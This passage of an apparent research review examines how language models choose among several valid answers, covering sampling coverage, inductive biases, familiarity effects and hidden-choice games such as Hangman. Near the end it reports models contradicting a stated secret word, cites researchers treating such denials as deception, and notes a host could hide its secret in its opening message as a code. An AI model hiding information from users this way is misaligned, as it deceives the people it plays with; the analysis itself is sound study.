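GPT-4o and Llama mostly repeated valid answers. Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek-R1 rarely did, and invalid proposals accounted for most of their loss in recovery. Few of those proposals were counted as different from one another, so they may have been repeated mistakes or replies that the checker could not read. Only GPT-4o and Llama fit the description of a model that keeps repeating the same few answers.

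The models mainly missed the longer Boolean hypotheses. GPT-5 recovered 68% of the hypotheses with up to three operators, but no model recovered any with four or five. The scoring may partly explain this, since about 4% of Grok 4's valid expressions had four or five operators, yet none counted as a recovered hypothesis.

In a follow-up, Chen and colleagues gave three models a single observation that fit 40 Boolean hypotheses and asked them to reason step by step. Gemini 2.5 Pro found 23, Grok 4 found 22 and GPT-4o found nine. According to its reasoning, GPT-4o stopped because it had covered all the possibilities. A model's statement that no other answers exist is therefore poor evidence that a task has only one.

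### How much should repeated sampling find?

To judge a recovery score, one needs to know how many different answers a given set of probabilities would produce. Suppose that a task has K valid answers, that a model gives answer i with probability p_i, and that it makes N independent draws. The probability that one draw misses answer i is 1 − p_i, so the probability that all N draws miss it is (1 − p_i)^N. The answer therefore appears at least once with probability 1 − (1 − p_i)^N. Adding this up over all the answers gives the expected number of different valid answers, and dividing by K gives the expected coverage:

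expected coverage = (1/K) Σ [1 − (1 − p_i)^N]

If a model picks uniformly among ten valid answers, each answer has a probability of 0.1 on any draw and a probability of 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%, of appearing at least once in ten draws. Expected coverage is therefore also about 65%. Even a model with no preference among the answers misses about a third of them on average, because some draws repeat earlier ones.

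Now suppose the model gives one answer a probability of 0.91 and each of the other nine 0.01. In ten samples, the first answer is almost certain to appear, and each of the others appears with probability 1 − 0.99^10, or about 9.6%. The expected number of different answers is therefore 1 + 9 × 0.096, or about 1.86, and the expected coverage is 19%.

### Did the models see their earlier proposals?

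The formula assumes independent draws, and the HypoSpace paper is unclear about whether its draws were independent. It says it takes "independent samples" from a fixed prompt, but its task description lists the history of earlier proposals among the model's inputs.

The models must have been able to see what they had already proposed, because their scores are too high for independent draws. On a block problem with 27 valid structures, 27 independent draws would cover at most 64% of the structures on average, and would reach 64% only if the model chose uniformly. GPT-5 averaged 99% and Grok 4 almost 100%. The chance that 27 independent, uniform draws would produce all 27 structures is about one in 40 billion.

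HypoSpace therefore measures whether a model can find another valid answer when it is shown the ones it has already given, which is closer to the listing experiment than to repeated sampling. A model could recover every valid hypothesis by always listing them in the same order, from simplest to most complex, so a high score does not mean that the model spreads its probability over many answers. Repetition is stronger evidence of failure here than in independent samples, because the earlier answers are in the model's input.

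### Consistency and coverage

Without that history, consistency and coverage depend on the same probabilities. If a model answers twice independently, the chance that its answers agree is the sum of the squared probabilities. The table compares this chance with expected coverage for four ways of spreading probability over ten valid answers.

| Probability of the favourite | Probability of each other answer | Two answers agree | Coverage, 10 draws | Coverage, 100 draws |
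|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 10% | 65% | almost 100% |
| 50% | 5.6% | 28% | 49% | almost 100% |
| 91% | 1% | 83% | 19% | 67% |
| 100% | 0% | 100% | 10% | 10% |

As a model's favourite answer becomes more probable, agreement rises and coverage falls. A researcher who asked the model in the third row the same question twice could report that it is 83% consistent, while one who drew ten answers could report that it misses four fifths of the possible answers. Both would be describing the same preference for one answer. In programming tasks too, repeated samples may all follow one reading of a request that allows several.

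Coverage and consistency are less closely related in the sequence experiment, where the two conversations contain different questions. A model that strongly preferred 19 in one conversation and the bitwise rule in the other would have both poor coverage and poor consistency.

A model with low coverage in independent samples may still be able to produce the other answers. The model in the third row would rarely give anything but its most common answer in ten separate conversations. But it might give all nine others if it were shown that answer and repeatedly asked for a different one, as the strongest models nearly did with the block structures.

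## What decides which valid answer a model gives?

A model's answers in two separate conversations may match just because it tends to give the same valid answer in both. Testing this explanation requires measuring which valid answer the model gives most often, and whether that changes with the prompt.

An inductive bias is a tendency to pick one of several solutions that fit the data. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) gives the example of a learner who is told that the string "1,2 -> 3" is valid and must guess another valid string. One learner might guess "3,4 -> 5", which continues along the number line, while another might guess "3,4 -> 3", which reuses a character from the original. If each learner always repeated its own guess, both would get the same consistency score.

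### Examples that two features explain

Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*, built a test that shows the bias directly. They gave a model 16 labelled texts in which two features predict the label equally well. For example, positive film reviews are all labelled 1 and negative restaurant reviews are all labelled 0, so the label could stand for either sentiment or subject. The model then had to label texts on which the two features disagree, such as positive restaurant reviews. If it labels a positive restaurant review 1, it is following sentiment, and if it labels it 0, it is following the subject.

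The score for a feature h is the share of test texts on which the model's label f(x) matches the label h(x) that the feature would give:

h-accuracy = (1/N) Σ 1[f(x) = h(x)]

The term in brackets is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise, and N was 1,200. The two features always disagree on the test texts, so their scores add up to 100%. A score of 50% is hard to interpret, because a model that ignores both features and always answers 1 would also score 50%.

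In January 2023, the team tested the original GPT-3 (davinci) and text-davinci-002, a version trained further to follow instructions. The table shows how often each model followed the "default" feature, the one the dataset's own labels describe.

| Default feature | Competing features | davinci | text-davinci-002 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of a review | source, length, final punctuation, a particular word, capitals | 89% | 97% |
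| Whether one sentence implies another | genre, length, negation, shared words | 32% | 66% |
| Yes-or-no answer to a question | question word, question structure, shared words, passage length | 38% | 73% |
| Toxicity of a comment | gender, sexuality, race or religion mentioned, length, capitals | 46% | 46% |

On average, both models strongly favoured sentiment, though davinci followed it 98% of the time when the alternative was length and only 56% when the alternative was the source of the review. On the two tasks with pairs of texts, davinci leaned towards the competing features and text-davinci-002 towards the default ones, perhaps because text-davinci-002's extra training included similar tasks.

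A preference of 97% would make a model's answers agree across almost any pair of prompts. The 66% preference could mean that the model followed the default feature on the same two thirds of the texts every time, or that it switched unpredictably. If it switched independently on every text, two labels for the same text would agree only 55% of the time (0.66² + 0.34²). Comparing the labels text by text would show which happened.

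### Which preferences can a prompt change?

Si and colleagues then tried four ways to steer the models towards one feature. They replaced half the examples with counterexamples, which only the intended feature explains; replaced the labels 0 and 1 with meaningful ones such as "short" and "long"; added an instruction that named the feature; or added a short explanation after each example. The table shows how often text-davinci-002 followed the competing feature when they steered towards it.

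| Competing feature (default) | No steering | Counter­examples | Meaningful labels | Instruction | Explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source of review (sentiment) | 7.6% | 99.3% | 99.5% | 98.9% | 73.6% |
| Final punctuation (sentiment) | 0.9% | 2.0% | 3.4% | about 15% | 49.5% |
| Question word (answer) | 20.3% | 31.1% | 99.9% | 16.5% | 60.6% |
| Shared words (implication) | 39.2% | 51.9% | 36.1% | 35.4% | 42.3% |

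The model could evidently recognise a review's source, because it used that feature as soon as an instruction named it. It therefore had a real preference for sentiment when it initially labelled only 7.6% of reviews by source. The punctuation result is less clear. The model still labelled 98% of the texts by sentiment after eight counterexamples had made sentiment an invalid reading of the prompt. It may have had a very strong preference for sentiment, or it may have been unable to use punctuation reliably.

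Instructions worked only for text-davinci-002, the model trained to follow them. Averaged over all tasks, they raised its use of the competing feature by 24 points and lowered davinci's by 2.

### Comparing models with people

*Task Ambiguity in Humans and Language Models* (Tamkin, Handa and colleagues, 2022) introduced AmbiBench, a benchmark that gives people and models the same ambiguous examples. Each sentence combines two features. "The duck is in the canyon", for example, mentions an animal and an outdoor place. The benchmark has six features in three pairs, and the tester secretly chooses which feature determines the label.

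In one experiment, participants saw two labelled sentences whose labels could be explained by either of two features, such as location or animal. They then labelled a third sentence for which the two features gave different labels. When the instruction didn't say which feature to use, people and many of the models were right about half the time. They could still have had a preference, because a participant who always goes by location scores 100% when location is the hidden feature and 0% when the animal is, which averages 50%.

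People did score 100% when the hidden feature was negation ("is not" versus "is"), and Tamkin and colleagues suggest that humans find negation especially noticeable. If so, people should have scored close to zero when the hidden feature was the other one in the pair, which was whether the sentence contained a proper noun. Tamkin and colleagues mention no such drop in their discussion. The sample was also small, since 51 people spread over six features leaves eight or nine for negation.

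When the instruction named the feature, people made no mistakes on five of the six features. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 came close, and the other models did poorly. In another experiment, 96 people and the models labelled 20 sentences one at a time and saw the right answer after each. text-davinci-002 beat the people, although fatigue may have lowered the people's scores. Both the people and the models did worse than an ideal reasoner, which guesses until the examples separate the features and then makes no mistakes.

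Training could improve this skill. After training on 272 ambiguous examples from four of the tasks, davinci matched text-davinci-002 on the other two. Training on similar unambiguous examples did not help.

After the 20 sentences, the researchers asked the two strongest models to name the hidden category. The models sometimes could when it was religious leaders or proper nouns, but they struggled to name the other categories even though they labelled the sentences well. As in the rock-paper-scissors test, a model could follow a rule without being able to name it.

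A model's preference can also depend on the item. Tamkin and colleagues showed text-davinci-002 two commands that created online storage in a Japanese data centre for people with Japanese names. When asked to do the same for someone else, the model sometimes kept the Japanese location and sometimes changed it. It switched locations far more often for White American names than for Indian or Greek ones.

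### What newer tests add

These two studies tested models that OpenAI has since replaced, and each item had only two candidate features. *Is a Description Worth a Thousand Demonstrations?* (2026) uses 60 possible rules for sorting messages. Each rule requires particular values for two of six properties, and there are 15 pairs of properties with four combinations of values each. A broad note, such as one that says travel is one of the two properties, leaves 20 rules, and a specific note leaves two. For each new message, the researchers calculate what share of the remaining rules would sort it into group A. They compare the model's probability for group A with that share, instead of recording only which rule the model seems to follow.

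*Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (2026) builds two sets of examples for each task, one that several rules could explain and one that points more clearly to a single rule. The difference in accuracy between the two sets shows how much the ambiguity affects performance.

*Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) examines how ambiguous examples affect a model's internal activity. The intended task was to name a product's maker, as in "Gmail: Google". The researchers added examples such as "Hwasong-6: North Korea", which also fit the task of naming a product's country. These examples weakened the activity associated with makers and triggered the activity associated with countries. Ambiguous examples can therefore activate a competing interpretation as well as allow it.

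### Ambiguous names and familiar readings

*To Know or Not To Know?* tested whether a preference carries over from one kind of prompt to another. It used 49 names that can refer to a company or to something else, such as Apple, Jaguar and Boeing. Six models from 2022 to 2024 went through four experiments:

1. **Knowledge.** The models described each reading when the prompt named it, as in "fruit Apple". All 49 names passed.
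2. **Preference.** The models grouped a list of names, such as all the animals, by what they had in common. The reading they used counted as the preferred one.
3. **Application.** The models gave a property that was meant to fit only one reading, such as Apple's founding year or colour.
4. **Verification.** The models said whether the facts they had just given were correct.

In the third experiment, the models took the intended reading 85.3% of the time overall:

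| | Preferred reading | Other reading |
|---|---|---|
| Name alone ("Apple") | 85.4% | 74.5% |
| Name with a hint ("company Apple") | 99.0% | 85.1% |

The gap between the columns fits a preference that carries over from grouping names to answering questions about them, but the kind of question mattered more. On average across the published results for each name without a hint, the models took the intended reading for about 94% of the questions about companies and 67% of the others. For animals, the results run against the stated preference. All six models had grouped these names as animals, yet they took the company reading every time when asked for a founding year and the animal reading only 64% of the time when asked for a speed.

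When asked for "the speed for Jaguar", none of the six models took the animal reading, but all six did when the prompt said "an animal Jaguar". A likely reason is that a speed could belong to the animal or the car, whereas a founding year fits only the company. If the models gave the speed of a car, the study marked a valid answer as wrong.

The researchers attribute the preferences to familiarity, which they estimated from Wikipedia page views. Boeing the company had 10.8 million views and its founder had 0.7 million, and no model read the name as the founder's when asked for Boeing's date of birth. Tesla and Disney had more views as people than as companies, and most or all of the models read them as people. Other names do not fit this pattern. For example, Hershey the company had nearly three times as many views as the place, yet every model read the name as the place when asked for Hershey's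 area.

Newer work supports part of this account. *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models* (2026) found that how often a name occurs in training data correlates strongly with its Wikipedia popularity, so page views are a reasonable substitute for training data counts. In *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026), models chose "none of the above" only 11% of the time when it was the correct answer, and the most popular name 34% of the time. In *Characterizing Bias* (2025), however, most models choosing among Chinese names showed no significant link between their choices and a name's online popularity.

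In the verification experiment, GPT-3.5 fully confirmed its founding years for 35 of 49 companies but none of its six dates of birth. When asked to explain one rejection, it wrote that December 5, 1901 was not Walt Disney's date of birth and that he was born on December 5, 1901. The prompt's instruction to answer no when unable to answer inflates the number of rejections. Counting at least one yes in five attempts as a confirmation reduces it, since a model that answered yes 20% of the time would still confirm 67% of the facts (1 − 0.8⁵).

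### Do models prefer the simplest explanation?

A model could prefer simpler answers even when all the answers are unfamiliar. *Do Language Models Follow Occam's Razor?* (Sun and Saparov, 2025) tested this with invented categories. For example, suppose all rompuses and all sarpers are dalpists. Amy is a rompus, Pamela is a sarper and Jerry is a dalpist, and all three are rainy. The simplest explanation is that all dalpists are rainy, but it is also valid to say that all rompuses are rainy, all sarpers are rainy and Jerry is rainy.

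They scored explanations in three ways. Weak accuracy requires an explanation to account for every observation, and strong accuracy requires it to match the simplest one. The third score, quality, measures how much work each hypothesis does:

quality = (average uses per hypothesis in the answer) / (average uses per hypothesis in the simplest answer)

A hypothesis has one "use" each time it appears in a proof of an observation. An answer that leaves any observation unexplained scores zero. In the example, the simplest hypothesis explains all three observations, so it has three uses. The alternative has three hypotheses with one use each, so its quality is 1/3. Three human judges chose the best of three explanations for each of 100 problems, and the score matched their majority choice 79% of the time.

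Difficulty depended on the number of levels in the tree of categories and on whether one or several facts were missing. With one level and one missing fact, every model scored above 80% on both kinds of accuracy. With several missing facts, moving from one level to two cut accuracy from above 80% to below 50% for every model except GPT-4o, even though the average number of hypotheses needed rose only from 3.0 to 3.5. With four levels, every model still explained all the observations in at least 20% of problems but rarely found the simplest explanation.

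A 2026 revision added o3 and GPT-5.4, which did better than Llama 3 70B. With prompts that encouraged reasoning, weak accuracy was often nearly perfect on the smaller trees, but strong accuracy was clearly lower and fell faster as the trees grew.

Models often added an unnecessary hypothesis to the right one or repeated an observation as its own explanation. The printed prompts include an instruction to give hypotheses that explain all the observations, but no instruction to give the simplest ones. The results therefore show that models often do not give the simplest explanation by default, but they do not show whether models could find it if asked.

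*In-Context Occam's Razor* (Deora, Vasudeva et al., 2025) reports the opposite tendency in an easier task. The researchers showed GPT-4 labelled strings of binary digits. The labels fitted two rules, one that copied the first digit and one that took the majority of the second, fourth and fifth. On new strings where the rules disagreed, GPT-4 consistently followed the copying rule. Small models trained from scratch also chose the simpler of two kinds of pattern when both fitted.

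They explain this with Bayesian reasoning, in which a complex family of rules spreads its probability over more members. For strings of five digits, five rules copy one digit and ten take the majority of three. If both families start equally likely, each copying rule has a probability of 10% and each majority rule 5%. When the examples fit only one rule from each family, the copying rule is twice as likely.

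The two results can both be true, because GPT-4 only had to label new strings, while Sun and Saparov's models had to write out their hypotheses. If one model behaved both ways, it would follow a simple rule when predicting and state a more complicated one when explaining. A consistency test that used both tasks would detect the mismatch whenever the two rules gave different predictions.

### Telling a preference from other influences

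A frequent answer need not reflect a stable preference. Models often pick the number seven in guessing games, for example, but a tester would have to vary the prompt to learn whether they favour the number itself or respond to the way the game is worded. Different changes to a test isolate different influences:

| Possible influence | What to change | Sign that it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | Paraphrase the prompt | The favoured answer changes |
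| Order or position of examples | Rearrange the same examples | The favoured answer changes |
| Label names | Swap the labels | The model keeps the label and drops the feature |
| Familiarity | Use invented or equally familiar names | The preference disappears |
| Inability to use the other rule | State the other rule outright | The model still cannot apply it |

The position of examples in a prompt can by itself change a model's answer. In *Where to show Demos in Your Prompt*, Cobbina and Zhou (2025) moved the same examples to different places in the prompt and found that the predictions of ten open models changed, especially those of the smaller ones. Si and colleagues shuffled their examples and corrected for a bias towards either label, which keeps order and labels from distorting the average but does not show how often the answer to a given item changes.

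In the study of ambiguous names, a model's preferred reading depended partly on how the task was worded. Paraphrasing the grouping task made a significant difference, so the researchers took a majority vote over four versions. Twenty formatting changes, such as capital letters or extra punctuation, had no significant effect.

To separate familiarity from other cues, *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut* (2025) asked models which of two things has the larger value of some quantity. For each pair, the researchers recorded whether the right answer was the more popular option, came first in the prompt, was more closely associated with words for "large", and matched the figures the model gave. When these cues favor different options, the model's choice shows which cues it follows. Sun and Saparov avoided the problem by inventing their categories.

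A model's preference may also change with the prompt or model version. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *What Prompts Don't Say*, collected 60 requirements that a developer might leave out of a prompt, such as a summary at the start of a response. In 41.1% of cases, models met an unstated requirement at least 98% of the time. But when requirements were unstated, success rates varied more than twice as much across prompts as when they were stated, and large drops after a model update were almost twice as common. For example, when the prompt did not ask for responses that were easy to skim, the August 2024 version of GPT-4o was 48% less likely to produce them than the May version.

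## Does a model that says it has made a hidden choice hold to it?

In a hidden-choice task, a model must pick something, keep it secret and answer questions about it. Any pick is valid at the start, so a tester can only check whether the later answers all fit one pick. The best-known example is Twenty Questions, where one player thinks of an object and the other tries to identify it with yes-or-no questions.

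Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, argue that, unlike a person, a chat model answering questions in a game of twenty questions does not pick an object at the start. It only has to give answers compatible with its earlier ones. If it has said the object is alive and smaller than a cat, the object could still be a mouse or a sparrow, and the model need not have settled on either.

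"Role play with large language models" describes a check based on twenty questions, in which the model is asked to think of an object and the user tries to guess it. The check works in any chat interface with a button for regenerating the last reply. The user gives up, asks what the object was, and then regenerates the answer. Sometimes the model names a different object that also fits all its earlier answers, which could not happen if it had settled on one object at the start and stuck to it. The paper does not report how often this happens, but later experiments have measured it.

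### Where could a choice be stored?

A model computes each reply from the text in its input, and the chat software resends the whole conversation at every turn. A choice made in one turn can affect the next only if something carries it over. *Remembering a Number Without Revealing It* (Kocakir and Ugurdag, 2026) reviews the ways this could happen. The table is adapted from one in that paper.

| Place | Can it hold a secret for one game? |
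|---|---|
| The model's weights | No, they are the same for every user and do not change during a conversation |
| The visible conversation | Only by showing the secret to the user |
| The cache of intermediate results | No, it depends only on the text and the weights |
| Hidden reasoning | Yes, if the interface keeps it and the model writes the secret there |
| Long-term memory about the user | Not privately, because the user can inspect it |
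| A separate store outside the model | Yes |

Shanahan and colleagues mention one exception for the visible conversation, which is that a model could record its object there in code.

Interfaces differ in how they treat hidden reasoning. According to OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API*, which covers o3 and o4-mini, the system discards a model's reasoning after each turn and keeps only the inputs and outputs. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* tells developers to drop earlier reasoning once the model has given a final answer.

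Other interfaces can keep the model's reasoning between messages. OpenAI's *Conversation state* includes code that requests the reasoning in encrypted form so that a developer can send it back with the next message. According to Anthropic's documentation, its API keeps earlier reasoning by default for Claude Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and later models in those two lines, but removes it for older models and all Haiku models. Results from an interface that discards reasoning may therefore not apply to one that keeps it.

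If nothing hidden carries over, two conversations with the same text put the model in the same state. In *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, Shkolnikov (2026) told two open models to secretly choose one of ten options and reply only "DONE". Every conversation was identical up to that reply, yet the models later named different options in different runs. The differences must have arisen when the models answered, because nothing in any run could have recorded a separate choice.

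The same models held to a choice that was in their input. When the prompt stated that the secret choice was number 8, they assigned it a probability of about 99.9%. When Shkolnikov let a model pick at random and put the result into the conversation, its later answers favoured that pick about 99% of the time.

### Do the "yes" probabilities add up to one?

Huang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*, test for a hidden choice with a simple identity. Suppose an honest player picks a number x from 1 to n before hearing any question. The player says yes to "Is it i?" exactly when x = i, so the probability of a yes is the probability that x = i. Adding these up over all the numbers gives

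Σ P(yes to i) = Σ P(x = i) = 1

A player who always picks 7 has a probability of 1 for that number and 0 for the others. A player who picks at random from ten numbers has a probability of 0.1 for each. The probabilities add up to 1 in both cases.

The researchers told 17 models to think of a number from 1 to 10, then asked about one number per conversation, with 200 conversations for each number.

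| Model (2024–25) | Sum of "yes" rates |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 1.195 |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 1.085 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.980 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.640 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.465 |
| o3-mini | 0.205 |
| The other 11 models | below 0.05 |

Seven of the 11 models in the last row never answered yes. Another has a published sum of −0.005, which is impossible and presumably a misprint. Huang and colleagues suggest that the models simply give the more likely answer, since a guess at a number from 1 to 10 is usually wrong.

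A sum far from 1 rules out an honest host with a fixed choice, but a sum of 1 does not show that a choice exists. A host with no number in mind could say yes to any question with a probability of 10%, and its probabilities for the ten numbers would sum to exactly 1. But if a tester made ten copies of one conversation and asked about a different number in each, this host would say yes exactly once in only 39% of cases (10 × 0.1 × 0.9⁹). It would say no to all ten numbers in 35% of cases and yes to two or more in 26%.

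When asked whether its number was 7, GPT-4o said yes in 60.5% of conversations. It said yes to 6 in 20% and to 8 in 12.5%, and sometimes to other numbers. It had not fixed a choice before the question. The model's acknowledgement that it had thought of a number was the same fixed text in every trial, so every conversation was identical until the question. A choice already fixed at that point would have been the same number each time, with a "yes" rate of 100% for that number and 0% for the rest. GPT-4o's "yes" rates still summed to close to 1, and they looked like those of a player who usually picks 7.

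Its sum also varied erratically with the range of numbers. It was 0 for two numbers, 2.18 for three, 0.92 for seven, 2.03 for nine and 0.08 for twenty. The value near 1 for ten numbers therefore looks like a coincidence.

Because the acknowledgement was fixed, the reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini had no earlier turn in which to reason and write down a number. Huang and colleagues conclude that internal reasoning did not solve the problem, but their result does not show how these models would do in a game that gave them that turn and kept the reasoning.

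### How long can a host avoid contradicting itself?

Huang and colleagues' second experiment, the yes-no game, tests for contradictions within a single conversation. The model secretly picks an object and answers up to 250 questions comparing the object's volume, length, weight, density or hardness with that of other objects. It fails when no object could satisfy all its answers, for example if it says the object is heavier than an elephant and lighter than a cat.

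GPT-4o contradicted itself after about 75 questions on average and got through all 250 in 13.5% of games. GPT-4o mini lasted 41 questions on average and failed every game. To find out why GPT-4o failed, the researchers gave it some of the missing information:

| What GPT-4o received | Average questions before a contradiction | Games without a contradiction |
|---|---|---|
| Only the instructions | 74.6 | 13.5% |
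| The correct ranking of objects | 55.3 | 3.0% |
| The chosen object, repeated at every question | 68.3 | 21.0% |
| Both | 87.8 | 27.5% |

They conclude that the main obstacle is keeping a hidden object in mind. The last two rows don't fit this explanation well. When the prompt named the object at every question, GPT-4o had nothing to remember, but it still contradicted itself in 79% of games. Adding the correct ranking only reduced this to 72.5%. Most of the failures therefore seem to come from mistakes in comparing objects. If these mistakes were independent and each one caused a contradiction, a rate of about one in 200 questions would be enough to produce the 72.5% over 250 questions.

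Models did much better at Twenty Questions in *Multi-Turn Puzzles* (Badola, Simon and colleagues, 2025). The prompt listed 80 to 100 words to choose from, along with each word's attributes. A program then asked up to 20 questions, and the model's earlier answers had already settled about a fifth of the questions about attributes. A model lost only if it contradicted itself. Gemini 2.0 Pro won 95.5% of its games, Flash 91.2% and Flash-Lite 82.5%.

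The two results are compatible, because the second game was shorter and put all the relevant facts in the prompt. Among the other models tested, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged only about six turns per game. A model can win every game just by checking each new answer against the old ones, so a high score does not show that it picked a word.

Huang and colleagues' third experiment shows how a model can be consistent without an earlier choice. The user asks the model to think of four numbers, then gives instructions for copying, moving and removing them, as in a card trick. At the end, the model must name the last remaining number and one set aside earlier. The routine guarantees that these are equal. DeepSeek-R1 gave equal numbers in all 150 trials. The experiment again used fixed text in place of the model's intermediate replies, so the model could not reason until after the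 final question. It must have picked the four numbers at that point and worked through the whole routine at once.

### Copying the conversation

A forking test, which uses a different question in each copy of a conversation, can reveal inconsistencies that a single conversation hides. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs*, copied the conversation after every turn of a guessing game and asked the model in each copy which of ten candidates it had selected.

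GPT-4o never contradicted itself in the main conversation, but when the candidates were numbers, the number it named in copies of that conversation changed on 43% of turns. It ran at temperature zero, so random sampling did not cause the changes.

Luo and colleagues trained the open model Qwen2.5-14B to keep naming the same number. After training, the model changed its number on 14% of turns, down from 37%, but it still contradicted itself in every game. Naming the same number each time and giving answers that fit it are evidently different skills.

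Luo and colleagues describe the changes as drift in the model's internal belief. Shkolnikov replies that the model may never have held a belief, because it is asked for a number after different text in each copy and may produce one on the spot. In Shkolnikov's own version of the test, the model kept naming different options when it had only been told to choose, but the changes almost disappeared when the context stated a choice.

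### The Hangman experiment

In *LLMs Can't Play Hangman*, Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026) tested whether models could host Hangman, in which the host picks a secret word and shows where each correctly guessed letter occurs. After four turns, the researchers forked the conversation into several copies. In one copy, they asked for the word. In each of the others, they asked whether the secret was a particular candidate. The five candidates included the word the model had revealed, and all were meant to fit the game so far. To pass, the model had to say yes to the revealed word and no to the other four.

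Each model played 50 games under each condition, at a temperature of 0.3. The table shows the percentage passed.

| Condition | GPT-OSS 20B | GPT-OSS 120B | Qwen3 32B | Qwen3 235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No private memory | 2 | 12 | 4 | 12 |
| All earlier reasoning kept | 94 | 82 | 94 | 98 |
| Private notes, updated when the model decides to | 50 | 72 | 12 | 78 |
| Private notes, updated after every turn | 76 | 98 | 92 | 100 |

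(The figures for private notes are for the version that rewrites all the notes at each update.)

Scores of 2% to 12% are about what guessing would produce. A host that said yes to each candidate with probability q, independently of the others, would pass with probability q(1 − q)⁴, which is highest at 8.2%, when q is 1/5. The differences between models without memory are too small to interpret, since 2% is one game and 12% is six.

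Private memory made a large difference because it put the secret word back into the model's input. In one game, GPT-OSS 120B's notes listed the word "planet", the letters guessed and the lives remaining. Notes were usually under 100 tokens, about a tenth as long as the full reasoning.

Four existing memory systems, which store and retrieve information from the conversation, passed 0% to 14% of Hangman games. They recorded details such as the user's guesses, but not the secret word, because it had never appeared in the conversation.

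Baldelli and colleagues sort the failures into four types:

| Failure | What the host does |
|---|---|
| Leakage | Writes the secret in the visible conversation before the user asks for it |
| Over-confirmation | Says yes to the revealed word and to at least one other |
| State substitution | Says no to the revealed word and yes to another |
| All denial | Says no to every candidate |

Without private memory, GPT-OSS 120B often confirmed several words as its secret word in Hangman, while the 20B model usually denied them all. A model with no stored word could produce such denials just by giving the likelier answer in each copy of the conversation, though some researchers treat them as deception.

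The timing of the fork made little difference. When the researchers forked GPT-OSS 120B's games after two, four, six or eight turns, the model passed 8% to 18% of them without private memory and 96% to 98% with notes updated after every turn.

The researchers also ran a medical version, in which the model plays a patient with a hidden illness and a trainee doctor asks about symptoms. Without private memory, the models passed 2% to 26% of games. Private notes raised GPT-OSS 120B to 96% but Qwen3 32B only to 18%. The paper reports that Qwen3 32B often named the illness openly. With GPT-OSS 120B, one of the existing memory systems passed 50% of games, compared with 26% for the model alone, although the paper states that these systems did no better than models without memory.

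In November 2025, the team briefly tried Hangman in three commercial products, and all of them played without a stored word. Gemini 3's visible reasoning summary showed that it picked "GALAXY" at the start, but when the user asked about the letter A, it answered no because the word was "JUNGLE". When asked, all three products said they had no word, although the question strongly suggested that answer. The Claude model was Sonnet 4.5, for which Anthropic's developer interface removes earlier reasoning by default, so newer Claude models might do better.

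### Is a hidden choice impossible without private memory?

Baldelli and colleagues also offer a proof that chat models cannot do this without private memory. Let H be the visible conversation so far, x the user's new message and y the reply. A host without private memory draws its reply from probabilities that depend only on the visible text:

y ~ π(· | H, x)

The rules of the game determine the correct reply R(s, H, x) for each secret s. The paper defines two properties:

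- **Hidden-state consistency:** for some fixed secret s, every reply equals R(s, H, x).
- **Public underdetermination:** until the game's rules settle the secret, at least one other secret also fits the conversation.

The theorem states that no host without private memory can guarantee both. Suppose the user has guessed D, A and T, and the board shows "_ _ a _ _ t". Both "planet" and "peanut" fit. The user now guesses L, which is in "planet" but not in "peanut". The host sees the same text whichever word is the secret, so the probability that it says yes is the same for both words. It therefore cannot always answer correctly for both words.

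The argument is sound, but it does not prove the theorem as stated. A host could always use the word "planet". Its replies would depend only on the visible text, because the rule "answer as if the word were planet" needs no memory. They would always be correct for one fixed secret, so the host would have hidden-state consistency. The conversation above also fits "peanut", so the host would also have public underdetermination.

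The proof has a gap because it requires the same host to be correct for every secret that still fits, whereas the definition only requires replies that are correct for some secret. In the example, the host never has to give replies that are correct for "peanut".

Real models come fairly close to this. GPT-OSS 120B chose "planet" more often than any other word, and GPT-OSS 20B favoured "python". Training can also put a secret into a model's weights. *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* used models given extra training to hint at one secret word.

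That 2025 paper then looked for the word in the models' internal activity. Such a model has a fixed secret in every conversation without private notes.

A host could even change its word from game to game. It might open with "Let's play!" when the word is "planet" and "Ready when you are" when it is "peanut". The visible conversation would then contain the secret word, in a code the user doesn't know.

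The theorem can be repaired by requiring a secret that varies independently of the transcript, in the sense that the same visible text can go with different secrets. Call this random secret S, and suppose that the host's reply depends on nothing but the text. Then

P(correct reply) ≤ the largest value of P(R(S, H, x) = r | H, x) over all replies r

This is below 1 whenever two possible secrets require different replies. If "planet" and "peanut" are equally likely, the host can be right about the letter L at most half the time, because only "planet" contains an L. The repaired result covers the game people usually want to play, in which the word is new each time and nobody can work it out from the host's opening message.

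### Playing perfectly without a secret

Another weakness of the definition of hidden-state consistency is that it doesn't require the host to fix the secret in advance. Kocakir and Ugurdag show how much this matters with Bulls-and-Cows, a number game similar to Mastermind. The host picks a five-digit number with no repeated digits, then answers the other player's guesses by saying how many digits are in the right place (+) and how many belong elsewhere (−). If the secret is 12345, the guess 12385 scores +4 and 45987 scores −2.

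Only 27,216 numbers are possible, so a computer can list those that fit all the host's answers after every turn. If none is left, the host has contradicted itself. The researchers simulated a host that ignores the history and gives each guess a score that would be plausible on its own:

| After turn | Games with a contradiction |
|---|---|
| 2 | 12% |
| 4 | 52% |
| 5 | 79% |
| 6 | 98% |
| 7 | 100% |

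A host that took the history into account on 95% of turns still contradicted itself in 12% of games, and one that did so on 80% of turns contradicted itself in 41%.

A host that always takes the history into account never contradicts itself, even if it has no secret. At each turn, it picks a random number from those that still fit, scores the guess against that number, and then forgets it. Let |C_t| be how many numbers still fit after t answers, with |C₀| = 27,216. The probability that this host gives a particular series of answers is

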